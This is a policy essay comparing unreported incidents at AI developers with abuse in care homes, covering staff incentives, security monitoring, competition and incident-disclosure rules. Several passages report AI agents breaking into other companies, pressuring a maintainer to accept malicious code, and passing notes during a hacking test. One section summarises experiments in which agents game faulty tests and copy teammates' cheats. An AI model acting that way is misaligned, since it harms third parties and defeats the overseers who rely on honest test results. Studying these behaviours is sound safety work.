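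The same filing shows that employees' influence comes more from their market value than from formal power. Anthropic plans to give them a class of shares that can vote only on limited matters, while a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most questions. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic will be able to choose most of the board, so a serious report could get an independent hearing if it reaches the board.

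### From unskilled recruits to unfamiliar work

The London home hired inexperienced people without relevant training, whereas Anthropic is doing nearly the opposite. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company was filling a smaller share of technical posts with junior staff as AI agents took on more work. Junior recruits fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to a Chinese news account of the research, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

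Hiring experienced engineers instead of junior staff should improve reporting if people miss incidents because they lack skill. But students and junior staff made many of the complaints that led to the British hospital inquiries, so a company that hires fewer of them may also lose some of the people most likely to object. The experienced engineers will often have come from other technology companies and may share Anthropic's assumptions.

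Few staff at AI developers are low-skilled, but many are new. 华尔街见闻 reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so at least two-thirds of its staff had been there for less than a year. In Connecticut's group homes, that share could not have been much above 42% unless the workforce was growing. OpenAI has grown almost as fast. Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, counted 770 employees, up from 375 that February. By the time OpenAI had about 4,000 employees, at least four in five must have joined since Pasricha's count.

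These newcomers are also doing work that is new to everyone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and found that AI helped them succeed at tasks beyond their normal expertise. For example, a hypothetical security specialist can now use AI to write software for training models without having learned what usually goes wrong with it. Ashleigh Fox, the newly qualified nurse at Winterbourne View, could compare the hospital's restraints with what she had recently been taught. But no course or previous job teaches what thousands of cooperating AI agents normally do, so even a well-trained recruit may have nothing to compare them with.

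Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that Anthropic's employees often take questions to Claude instead of one another, which leaves fewer opportunities for mentoring. A colleague may well give a worse answer than Claude, but can also come to share the employee's worry and may remember seeing something similar recently.

AIWI's survey of insiders suggests that this kind of uncertainty is common. About half of respondents were not confident they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that regulators would understand such a concern or be able to act on it. The respondents may be unusual, and Labenz, who described the results, donates to AIWI and supports its campaign. Still, their uncertainty about what is serious resembles the disagreement among the 56 care workers over what counted as abuse, even though the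 respondents have far more education. Inexperienced hiring therefore remains a possible cause of failures to recognise incidents, but it needs a different name, because the problem is unfamiliar work and short tenure, and better recruitment would do little about either.

### Victims who can complain, and incidents without any

Residents of care homes depend on the people who may be mistreating them, and outsiders seldom hear them. Even filming the abuse didn't guarantee that anyone would put them first. In late 1999 a television producer telephoned Cambridge and described scenes of abuse later shown in a BBC programme about the Brompton care home in Medway. Cambridge advised telling the police, but had a strong impression that the programme makers feared a criminal investigation would stop the broadcast. The residents needed the producer to act on their behalf, but the producer also had a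 programme to protect. The programme was broadcast soon afterwards. Kent Police identified five assaults on five residents in 15 days of filming. They at first attacked the programme, then apologised for not taking the alleged crimes seriously.

The victims of an AI incident may be much better placed to report it than care residents are. Hugging Face had its own security staff and could hire investigators, call the police and publish what it knew. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an open-source software maintainer whom Anthropic's agents pressured to accept malicious code. Such a maintainer has fewer resources than Hugging Face but doesn't depend on Anthropic for food, medicine or a place to live, and can complain in public the same day.

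This makes it less likely that an incident will stay secret, but only if the victim notices it and can work out who was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose model had broken in, and two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing. Residents of the London home, by contrast, knew who had hit them but had great difficulty telling anyone.

Many incidents at AI developers have no victim yet. If a team switches off its monitoring for a weekend and nothing goes wrong, nobody outside the company has been harmed or can raise the alarm. The same is true when a model shows a dangerous ability in a test. In London, the abuse came to light when a resident told her mother, after staff had failed to speak up, but these incidents have no victim who could do the same.

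In the earlier invented chain, about 26% of incidents become known outside. If every incident also had an outside victim, and half of these victims noticed and complained regardless of what staff did, that share would rise to about 63%. If only one incident in ten had such a victim, it would rise to only about 30%, and staff would again be almost the only source of information.

With no victim, staff have no reason to despise or dehumanise anyone, so Wardhaugh and Wilding's explanations of cruelty mostly don't apply. But staff also never see an injured person, and a strange line in a log may be less likely to upset them enough to report it. Both points are inferences, and neither care research nor the evidence from AI developers tests them.

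### More records than anyone can read

A night worker in a care home can decide what to write in the log, or write nothing. At an AI developer, computers automatically record much of what agents do. Anthropic could therefore search its old test runs months later, while the panel in London could not recover outbursts that staff had never noted. Automatic records are the clearest advantage AI developers have over care homes, and they should make it less likely that incidents go unreported.

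The advantage of records depends on somebody reading them. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked, not counting agents that run entirely on their own. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In response, employees have built tools that summarise the output and monitor it for problems. This is sensible, but it means a person usually sees an incident only if software has flagged it first.

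Software that flags incidents will also flag many harmless events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents complete a million tasks, 100 of which involve a serious breach. A monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. Staff then receive 95 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so a reviewer who dismisses every warning will be right more than 99% of the time. People could learn to ignore such a system without being lazy or corrupt, and Anthropic's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated flags as false alarms.

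Someone must then decide whether a flagged entry is an incident. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff made that decision and let the hacking test continue. Better logs don't settle such questions; two Massachusetts agencies disagreed over the same records. At an AI developer, whoever decides often needs the knowledge of the team that ran the test, and that team also has the most to lose from stopping it. The London home had a similar problem, since the people best able to explain a resident's bruises were the staff on duty when they appeared.

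Nobody who read Pindown's log books acted on them, and the same could happen with an AI developer's computer logs. But an outsider can search computer logs quickly, and can search them again later with a better idea of what to look for. They are therefore more useful than paper for finding old incidents, even if they do no more than paper to stop a current one.

### Intimidation and security monitoring

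Nobody had authorised the intimidation in the London home, and it protected only the people doing it. At AI developers, most surveillance of staff is official. Companies investigate leaks, monitor their networks and limit access to valuable models. They have good reason to, because their secrets are far more valuable than a care home's, and a thief who copied a powerful model could use it without the developer's safeguards.

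Even legitimate monitoring can discourage reports, because employees who know about the tools can't tell how the security team intends to use them. Anthropic's employment research gives some idea of how much a developer can see. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers studied productivity using internal messages, calendars, records of AI use and measures of each employee's output. Nothing suggests that anyone used the data to find a whistleblower, but an employee with a concern might still assume that the company could, especially after learning that OpenAI had used an AI tool to trace leaks.

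Official monitoring probably affects staff differently from a threatening colleague. Staff who fear a colleague can safely write to a manager, and may speak freely when that colleague is on holiday. Monitoring is constant, so staff who fear it will avoid writing anything down, though they may still talk to a friend over lunch. If monitoring is the problem, staff will probably raise more concerns in person than in writing, and written concerns will probably fall after a well-publicised leak investigation. Confidential reporting channels that run on the employer's computers would also help less than they would in a care home. AIWI seems to have anticipated this, since it offers advice on digital privacy and, in a few cases, specially secured devices.

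Restricted access may matter more than monitoring, because it reduces the number of witnesses. If ten people see an incident and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 97%. With two witnesses, it is 51%. A small group also makes an anonymous report easier to trace. Labenz guesses that only hundreds of people worldwide, or perhaps a few thousand, will be able to spot the most critical dangers over the next few years. The number of witnesses in a care home depends on the shift, while at an AI developer managers and security staff decide how many people have access. Each person they add also increases the risk of theft.

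None of this amounts to colleagues informing on one another, and the evidence for that was weak even in care homes. Monitoring by the employer could produce the same silence at an AI developer, but it would need a different remedy, such as rules that keep the security team out of safety reports unless an independent person agrees.

### Cheating among AI agents

At an AI developer, agents work six hours for every employee hour, so bad habits can develop among agents as well as people. Care homes have no equivalent to these agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another, using 17 experiments with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session separately and agents in longer experiments once per round.

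The basic test worked like this:

1. An agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Correct code would always fail it.
2. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task properly was to stop and explain why.
3. In the team versions, the agent could open a shared record of teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".
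4. An agent cheated if it broke the rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

The results below come from different experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
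| An unlabelled cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents issued warnings, these held the final figure to 12%. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

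This resembles a deviant norm in several ways. The agents had been given the rule, and most followed it until they saw a teammate break it successfully. Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was recorded as accepted, and some wrote in their reasoning that past records suggested the approach was allowed. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. NASA engineers also found it harder to object to O-ring damage once the agency had officially accepted it.

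The resemblance is incomplete, because the agents also learned from an accepted cheat how to pass an otherwise impossible test. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat that came from nobody in particular, the number cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected. Some of the cheating may therefore have spread because agents copied a useful technique, without any sense that the group approved. The label experiments are better evidence that approval matters, because the code stayed the same.

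Replacing an agent also removed most of the effect of an earlier cheat, whereas new people at NASA kept making the old decisions. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had come across an accepted cheat broke the rule on the next problem, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% broke the rule.

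The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The main results come from one model, which accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures don't show how often such cheating starts by itself in a working company.

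The study tested only AI agents, which had no wages, friends, careers or fear of dismissal, so it is not evidence about human staff. Vaid used research on human conformity to predict how the agents would behave, but predicting their behaviour correctly doesn't confirm the theory for people. Language models learn from human writing and readily copy examples in front of them, so they could produce a similar pattern for different reasons. Seeing a colleague skip a safety check might make a researcher more likely to skip it too, but testing that would need a separate experiment with researchers.

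The study suggests that a developer with honest employees could still have a deviant norm among its agents. The employees would then need to hear about it, and some agents are willing to tell them. But an honest agent's note in the shared record made almost no difference to its teammates, as 78 of 84 still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. If such notes go only into logs that employees have no time to read, employees won't hear about the problem.

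### Likely effects on silence

Nobody has directly measured failure to report incidents at an AI developer, so the last column separately assesses how well the evidence establishes each difference and how well it links that difference to reporting.

| Feature of AI developers, compared with care homes | Likely effect on silence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are hard to replace and can find other work | Less likely, unless they leave without reporting | Good for the difference, weak for the effect |
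| Staff hold valuable shares they haven't yet earned | More likely, especially among recent recruits | Good for the difference, weak for the effect |
| Confidentiality terms limit outside advice | More likely | Weak |
| Staff believe in the company's mission | Unclear | Argument only |
| Fewer recruits are junior | Unclear: more skill, but fewer likely objectors | Good for Anthropic's hiring, weak for the effect |
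| Tenure is short and the work is new | More likely, through failure to recognise incidents | Good for tenure, moderate for the effect |
| Some victims are outsiders who can complain | Less likely to last | Moderate: a few known cases |
| Some incidents have no victim yet | More likely | Argument only |
| Computers keep detailed records automatically | Less likely, if someone searches them | Good: Anthropic found old incidents this way |
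| Agents produce more than staff can read | More likely, through failure to notice | Good for the difference, moderate for the effect |
| Employers monitor staff and investigate leaks | More likely, especially in writing | Weak |
| Restricted access leaves fewer witnesses | More likely | Argument only |
| Agents copy cheating that a system has accepted | More breaches for staff to notice; no known effect on staff's willingness to report | Strong for one model in experiments, none for people |

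## How competition between developers changes reporting

AI developers compete with one another, but many care providers also compete for contracts, so the difference is one of degree. In the London case, separate organisations bought the care, supplied it and managed the house. Cambridge argues that separating purchasing from providing "opened fractures in accountability", particularly over who monitors quality and protects residents. No agency or professional clearly led the co-ordination of services for the two residents. The market probably made it easier for each organisation to assume that another was monitoring the care, though it didn't cause the threats inside the home.

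The two markets differ more in how much a rival gains from an incident. Cambridge says purchasers may keep a failing care service because no other provider has room, or because other providers fear the risks of taking over an old service or the initial cost of a new one. A scandal at one home may therefore bring its competitors little business. An AI developer's business customers can often switch by sending their requests to another company's model, and a competitor with spare computing power can serve them at once.

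Most of an AI developer's customers can choose another provider, which the London residents couldn't do for themselves, but the people an AI agent harms may not be customers at all. AI developers also move faster than care providers, few of which would think a six-week delay worth announcing. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

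### Reasons to hide an incident and reasons to disclose it

A developer that admits an incident may lose customers to a competitor that has admitted nothing, but there is little evidence of how many would leave. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins at the end of July 2026. In mid-September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described the company as winning the AI race. But that was only seven weeks later, and OpenAI had made a similar admission nine days before Anthropic, so customers who wanted a developer with a clean record had one fewer option.

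Investigating an incident also takes people away from the next model. This fits David Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes. However, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". The agents had hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, and Hugging Face had already told the police and the public. OpenAI's response therefore doesn't show what it would do about an incident that nobody else knew of.

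Developers also have a reason to stay silent about incidents to protect trade secrets. A useful account of an incident often explains how the developer trained or tested the model, which competitors would like to know. Wei and Heim suggest that competition may discourage voluntary reporting, and note that developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to leave such details out of a public statement, but a developer could still give them to a regulator in confidence.

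Competition can also expose incidents. Journalists and outside researchers can build their reputations by finding a fault in a leading model, and a competitor can win customers by publicising one. In the clearest example from 2026, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own old tests, where it found incidents it had missed for months. Anthropic may have published the results out of conscience, or because it expected customers and officials to ask.

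No competitor exposed any of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. A competitor can't see another company's internal tests, and may hesitate to publicise a type of failure that its own models share.

Staff who change employers know much more. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how recruits carry information between developers. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says these companies nearly always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he concedes that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

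Amodei is describing a strategy that benefits his own company. His account also applies better to good practices than to incidents. A recruit can freely praise a published reporting policy, but confidentiality terms may prevent them from describing an incident that a former employer hid. A developer could therefore attract recruits with an impressive policy that its staff were afraid to use.

Competition probably encourages internal reporting but discourages external disclosure. A developer wants to learn of faults before they damage its product, so it has a commercial reason to encourage staff to report them to managers. Those managers then have a commercial reason not to tell anyone else. If this is right, developers under the most competitive pressure should receive the most internal reports for each incident they disclose. Testing this would require access to their internal logs.

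### When hiding an incident pays

Whether hiding an incident is cheaper than disclosing it may depend on how likely it is to come out anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that disclosure costs a developer $10 million, mostly in lost business. If the developer hides the incident, there is a 20% chance that it comes out, and the developer then loses the same $10 million plus another $30 million because more customers leave and officials investigate. Hiding costs $8 million on average (20% of $40 million), so it is cheaper than disclosing. If the chance of exposure rises to 40%, hiding costs $16 million on average and disclosing is cheaper. The two choices cost the same at 25%.

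A rule requiring every developer to disclose its incidents can change the result even if exposure becomes no more likely. Customers then can't easily find a competitor that looks cleaner, so a developer might lose only 4 by disclosing. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss from hiding is now 6.8 (20% of 34), so the developer loses less by disclosing.

The table gives the average cost to one developer when it and a competitor have each had an incident.

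| Chance of exposure | Competitor hides: cost of hiding | Competitor hides: cost of disclosing | Competitor discloses: cost of hiding | Competitor discloses: cost of disclosing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 4.4 | 10 | 3.7 | 4 | Hide in either case |
| 20% | 8 | 10 | 6.8 | 4 | Copy the competitor |
| 40% | 16 | 10 | 13.6 | 4 | Disclose in either case |

At 11%, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applies to their difficulty in slowing down. Each does better by hiding incidents, regardless of what the other does, yet both would do better if both disclosed (a loss of 4 each, compared with 4.4 if both hid). Keeping them honest would require a lasting extra penalty, although a penalty of 3 would be enough.

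At 20%, neither of two developers has a reason to change course alone, whether both hide their incidents or both disclose them. They would need a rule mainly to start disclosing, and a developer that trusted its competitor to follow might start without one.

In this example, getting every developer to disclose matters more than fines. If the chance of detection is 20%, a $1 million fine, the most Illinois can charge for a first violation, raises the expected cost of hiding an incident only from $8 million to $8.2 million. Getting every developer to disclose cuts the cost of disclosure from $10 million to $4 million.

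The calculation assumes that the developer knows about the incident, but Anthropic's three incidents went unnoticed until someone searched. A duty to disclose known incidents could discourage developers from searching. Wei and Heim mention that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they fear the records will be used against them in court.

It also treats a company as one person. An employee who reports an incident may lose their job, while a manager who hides one may have moved on before it comes out. The penalty of 30 falls on the company, so it may not influence the people who decide whether to report.

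The chance of exposure also varies between incidents. A break-in at another company may well come out, but a weekend with the monitoring switched off probably won't, so developers under a common rule could still hide incidents that have no victim. The cost of disclosure drops to 4 only if customers believe that competitors are reporting honestly. Otherwise, a developer that discloses five incidents may look worse than one that hides ten, just as American nursing homes that reported falls looked worse than those that hid them.

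### Competitors that share incidents

Airlines compete for passengers, but American aviation has one of the most successful systems for sharing incidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim give several reasons for its success:

- NASA runs the system, and NASA doesn't regulate airlines.
- NASA removes details that would identify the person reporting.
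- The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.
- The regulator involved the industry early in the design.

These protections suit a competitive industry, because readers of a report learn about the hazard without learning whom to blame. A government could easily ask an agency without enforcement powers to collect reports about AI. Removing identifying details would be harder, since there are only a few leading developers. If a report described hundreds of agents passing notes during a hacking test, people in the industry could probably guess whose they were. Another of aviation's voluntary programmes would also be hard to copy, because labour unions help to run it and AI developers have almost no unions.

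The railway regulator has tried to copy the aviation system. NASA runs the railway version too, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it didn't work. An impartial recipient and a promise of confidentiality are therefore not enough to get companies to join. Wei and Heim think AI developers may be just as hard to persuade.

Access to information can give competitors a reason to join an incident investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't regulate anyone, lets outside experts and companies join its investigations. They are more willing to help because they get to see what it finds. A joint investigation of an AI incident could give competing developers the same reason to help, but the developer that had the incident would want to protect its trade secrets from them.

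American nuclear operators share lessons from incidents through their own organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO also evaluates each plant in confidence, using teams that include staff from other operators. The operators had a strong common interest in preventing accidents, because another one anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Most also sold electricity as regional monopolies at the time, so they lost few customers by helping a plant in another state.

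AI developers may be starting to share that common interest, since an incident at one of them now leads politicians to ask about all of them. But they sell to many of the same customers, so helping a competitor is more likely to lose them business. Their nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to promote research and good practice, not to inspect one another.

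A strong federal regulator also backed INPO. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant kept running until 1987, when the regulator shut it down because operators were sleeping on duty. No American regulator has comparable power over AI developers.

Competitors that exchange information may also have to worry about competition law. Wei and Heim list this as a question that policymakers should settle for AI, citing Anthropic's 2023 comments to a US government agency. Legislators could remove the doubt by stating which exchanges of safety information are legal.

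When companies won't volunteer reports, a legal duty can produce them. By one estimate Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law requires it. That figure doesn't show what share of faults manufacturers report. Kesari's study provides better evidence that a duty has useful effects. Where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care.

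Companies also exploit gaps in such laws. Some states exempted encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers similarly exploited vague rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. They denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the same fault the regulator had identified. An AI developer with an equally vague duty to report could argue that agents passing notes to one another were a curiosity rather than an incident.

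### Calls for common rules in 2026

Several proposals from 2026 call for rules or limits that would apply to all leading developers at once. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, employees of AI developers asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports more than 1,200 signatories, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

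OpenAI endorsed the aim of the open letter from frontier lab employees, so its employees probably took less risk by signing than the staff who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024. The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that pacing AI development will require cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that it will be too late unless they lay the groundwork first. The letter's main request is about the speed of development, not reporting, but governments would struggle to decide when to slow development down if developers didn't tell them what had gone wrong.

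Amodei published his first plan on 12 September. He asked developers to host independent evaluators, democratic governments and the industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord reduces the competitive disadvantage of honest reporting only if each company expects the others to keep their promises.

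Amodei's second plan, of 30 November, would make the rules compulsory. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets out the plan. The most relevant principle would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and to disclose "serious incidents" attributed to it. Developers would share key sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators, which would answer part of the objection about trade secrets.

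The other principles could help indirectly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators inside each company might find incidents that managers had missed or concealed. The plan would also limit how quickly developers use much stronger models to build the next ones, and moderate the industry's speed of progress. If every developer had to wait, one that stopped to investigate an incident would fall less far behind the others.

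Amodei argues that rules must be compulsory because a single company that refused to follow them could endanger everyone. This argument is more convincing for dangerous models than for incident reporting. A single developer that hid its incidents might win some customers from honest competitors, but those competitors could still learn from one another's reports.

Some signs suggest that competitors would move together. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a similar one and said that OpenAI had taken a step with its own next model similar to Anthropic's delay. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that "there is no path forward without regulation". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact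 to keep humans in control.

These leaders want different things, though. Altman and Brockman propose limiting how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and none of the statements that VandeHei and Allen quote from Amodei's competitors mentions disclosing incidents. VandeHei and Allen add that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the September essay. Developers might all favour regulation in general but oppose a rule requiring them to publish their own failures.

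### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks argues that the plan imposes fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb but businesses that run many small custom models can't. In a hypothetical example, a fixed cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million.

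The objection is stronger against requiring evaluators than against requiring disclosure. Evaluators cost money even in a year without incidents, while a small developer with no serious incidents would have little to disclose, though it would still need enough monitoring to know that it had none. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and alter, so exempting every small developer would leave a gap.

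Sacks has also been less hostile to rules for the largest developers than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his October post about a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". The draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and Sacks expects that threshold to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. Bommasani and colleagues had already advised policymakers to keep such thresholds adjustable as the technology developed. A threshold that rose over time would answer much of his complaint.

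Karpf's objection would apply even if the rules covered only the five largest developers. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doesn't think the leading company should set the rules. The danger for reporting is that such a company could influence how a law defines a serious incident. A large developer might prefer a definition that includes break-ins, which outsiders often discover anyway, but excludes failed tests and disabled monitoring. Nothing suggests that Amodei has proposed this, but the carmakers' behaviour shows how much can depend on the wording.

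Avoiding capture may also make a reporting system less effective. Aviation's voluntary programmes rely on a close working relationship between the regulator and the industry, and Wei and Heim warn that a similar relationship in AI could raise concerns about capture. A regulator that kept its distance would be more independent but might receive fewer voluntary reports. One solution is for one agency to collect reports for learning and another to enforce the law. Wei and Heim find that few systems manage both learning and enforcement.

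Disclosure rules might help smaller competitors. Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can advance competition as well as accountability. If customers could compare developers' incident records, a small company could use a good record to win business from a famous one, provided someone checked the records.

A federal law is unlikely soon. Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Stanton reports that Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, plan to make AI regulation a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Cohen also thinks disclosing errors and AI systems' independent actions would have an important effect on how companies behave.

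Even a federal law might not reach every competitor. If American customers could switch to a foreign model whose developer disclosed nothing, honest reporting would again put American developers at a disadvantage. Amodei would limit Chinese competition through export controls and better security, which might slow Chinese developers down but wouldn't make them report incidents. In his essay, he also welcomes White House steps towards an incident reporting hotline with China. A hotline could carry an urgent warning between the two governments, but each government could pass on only what it had learned from its own developers.
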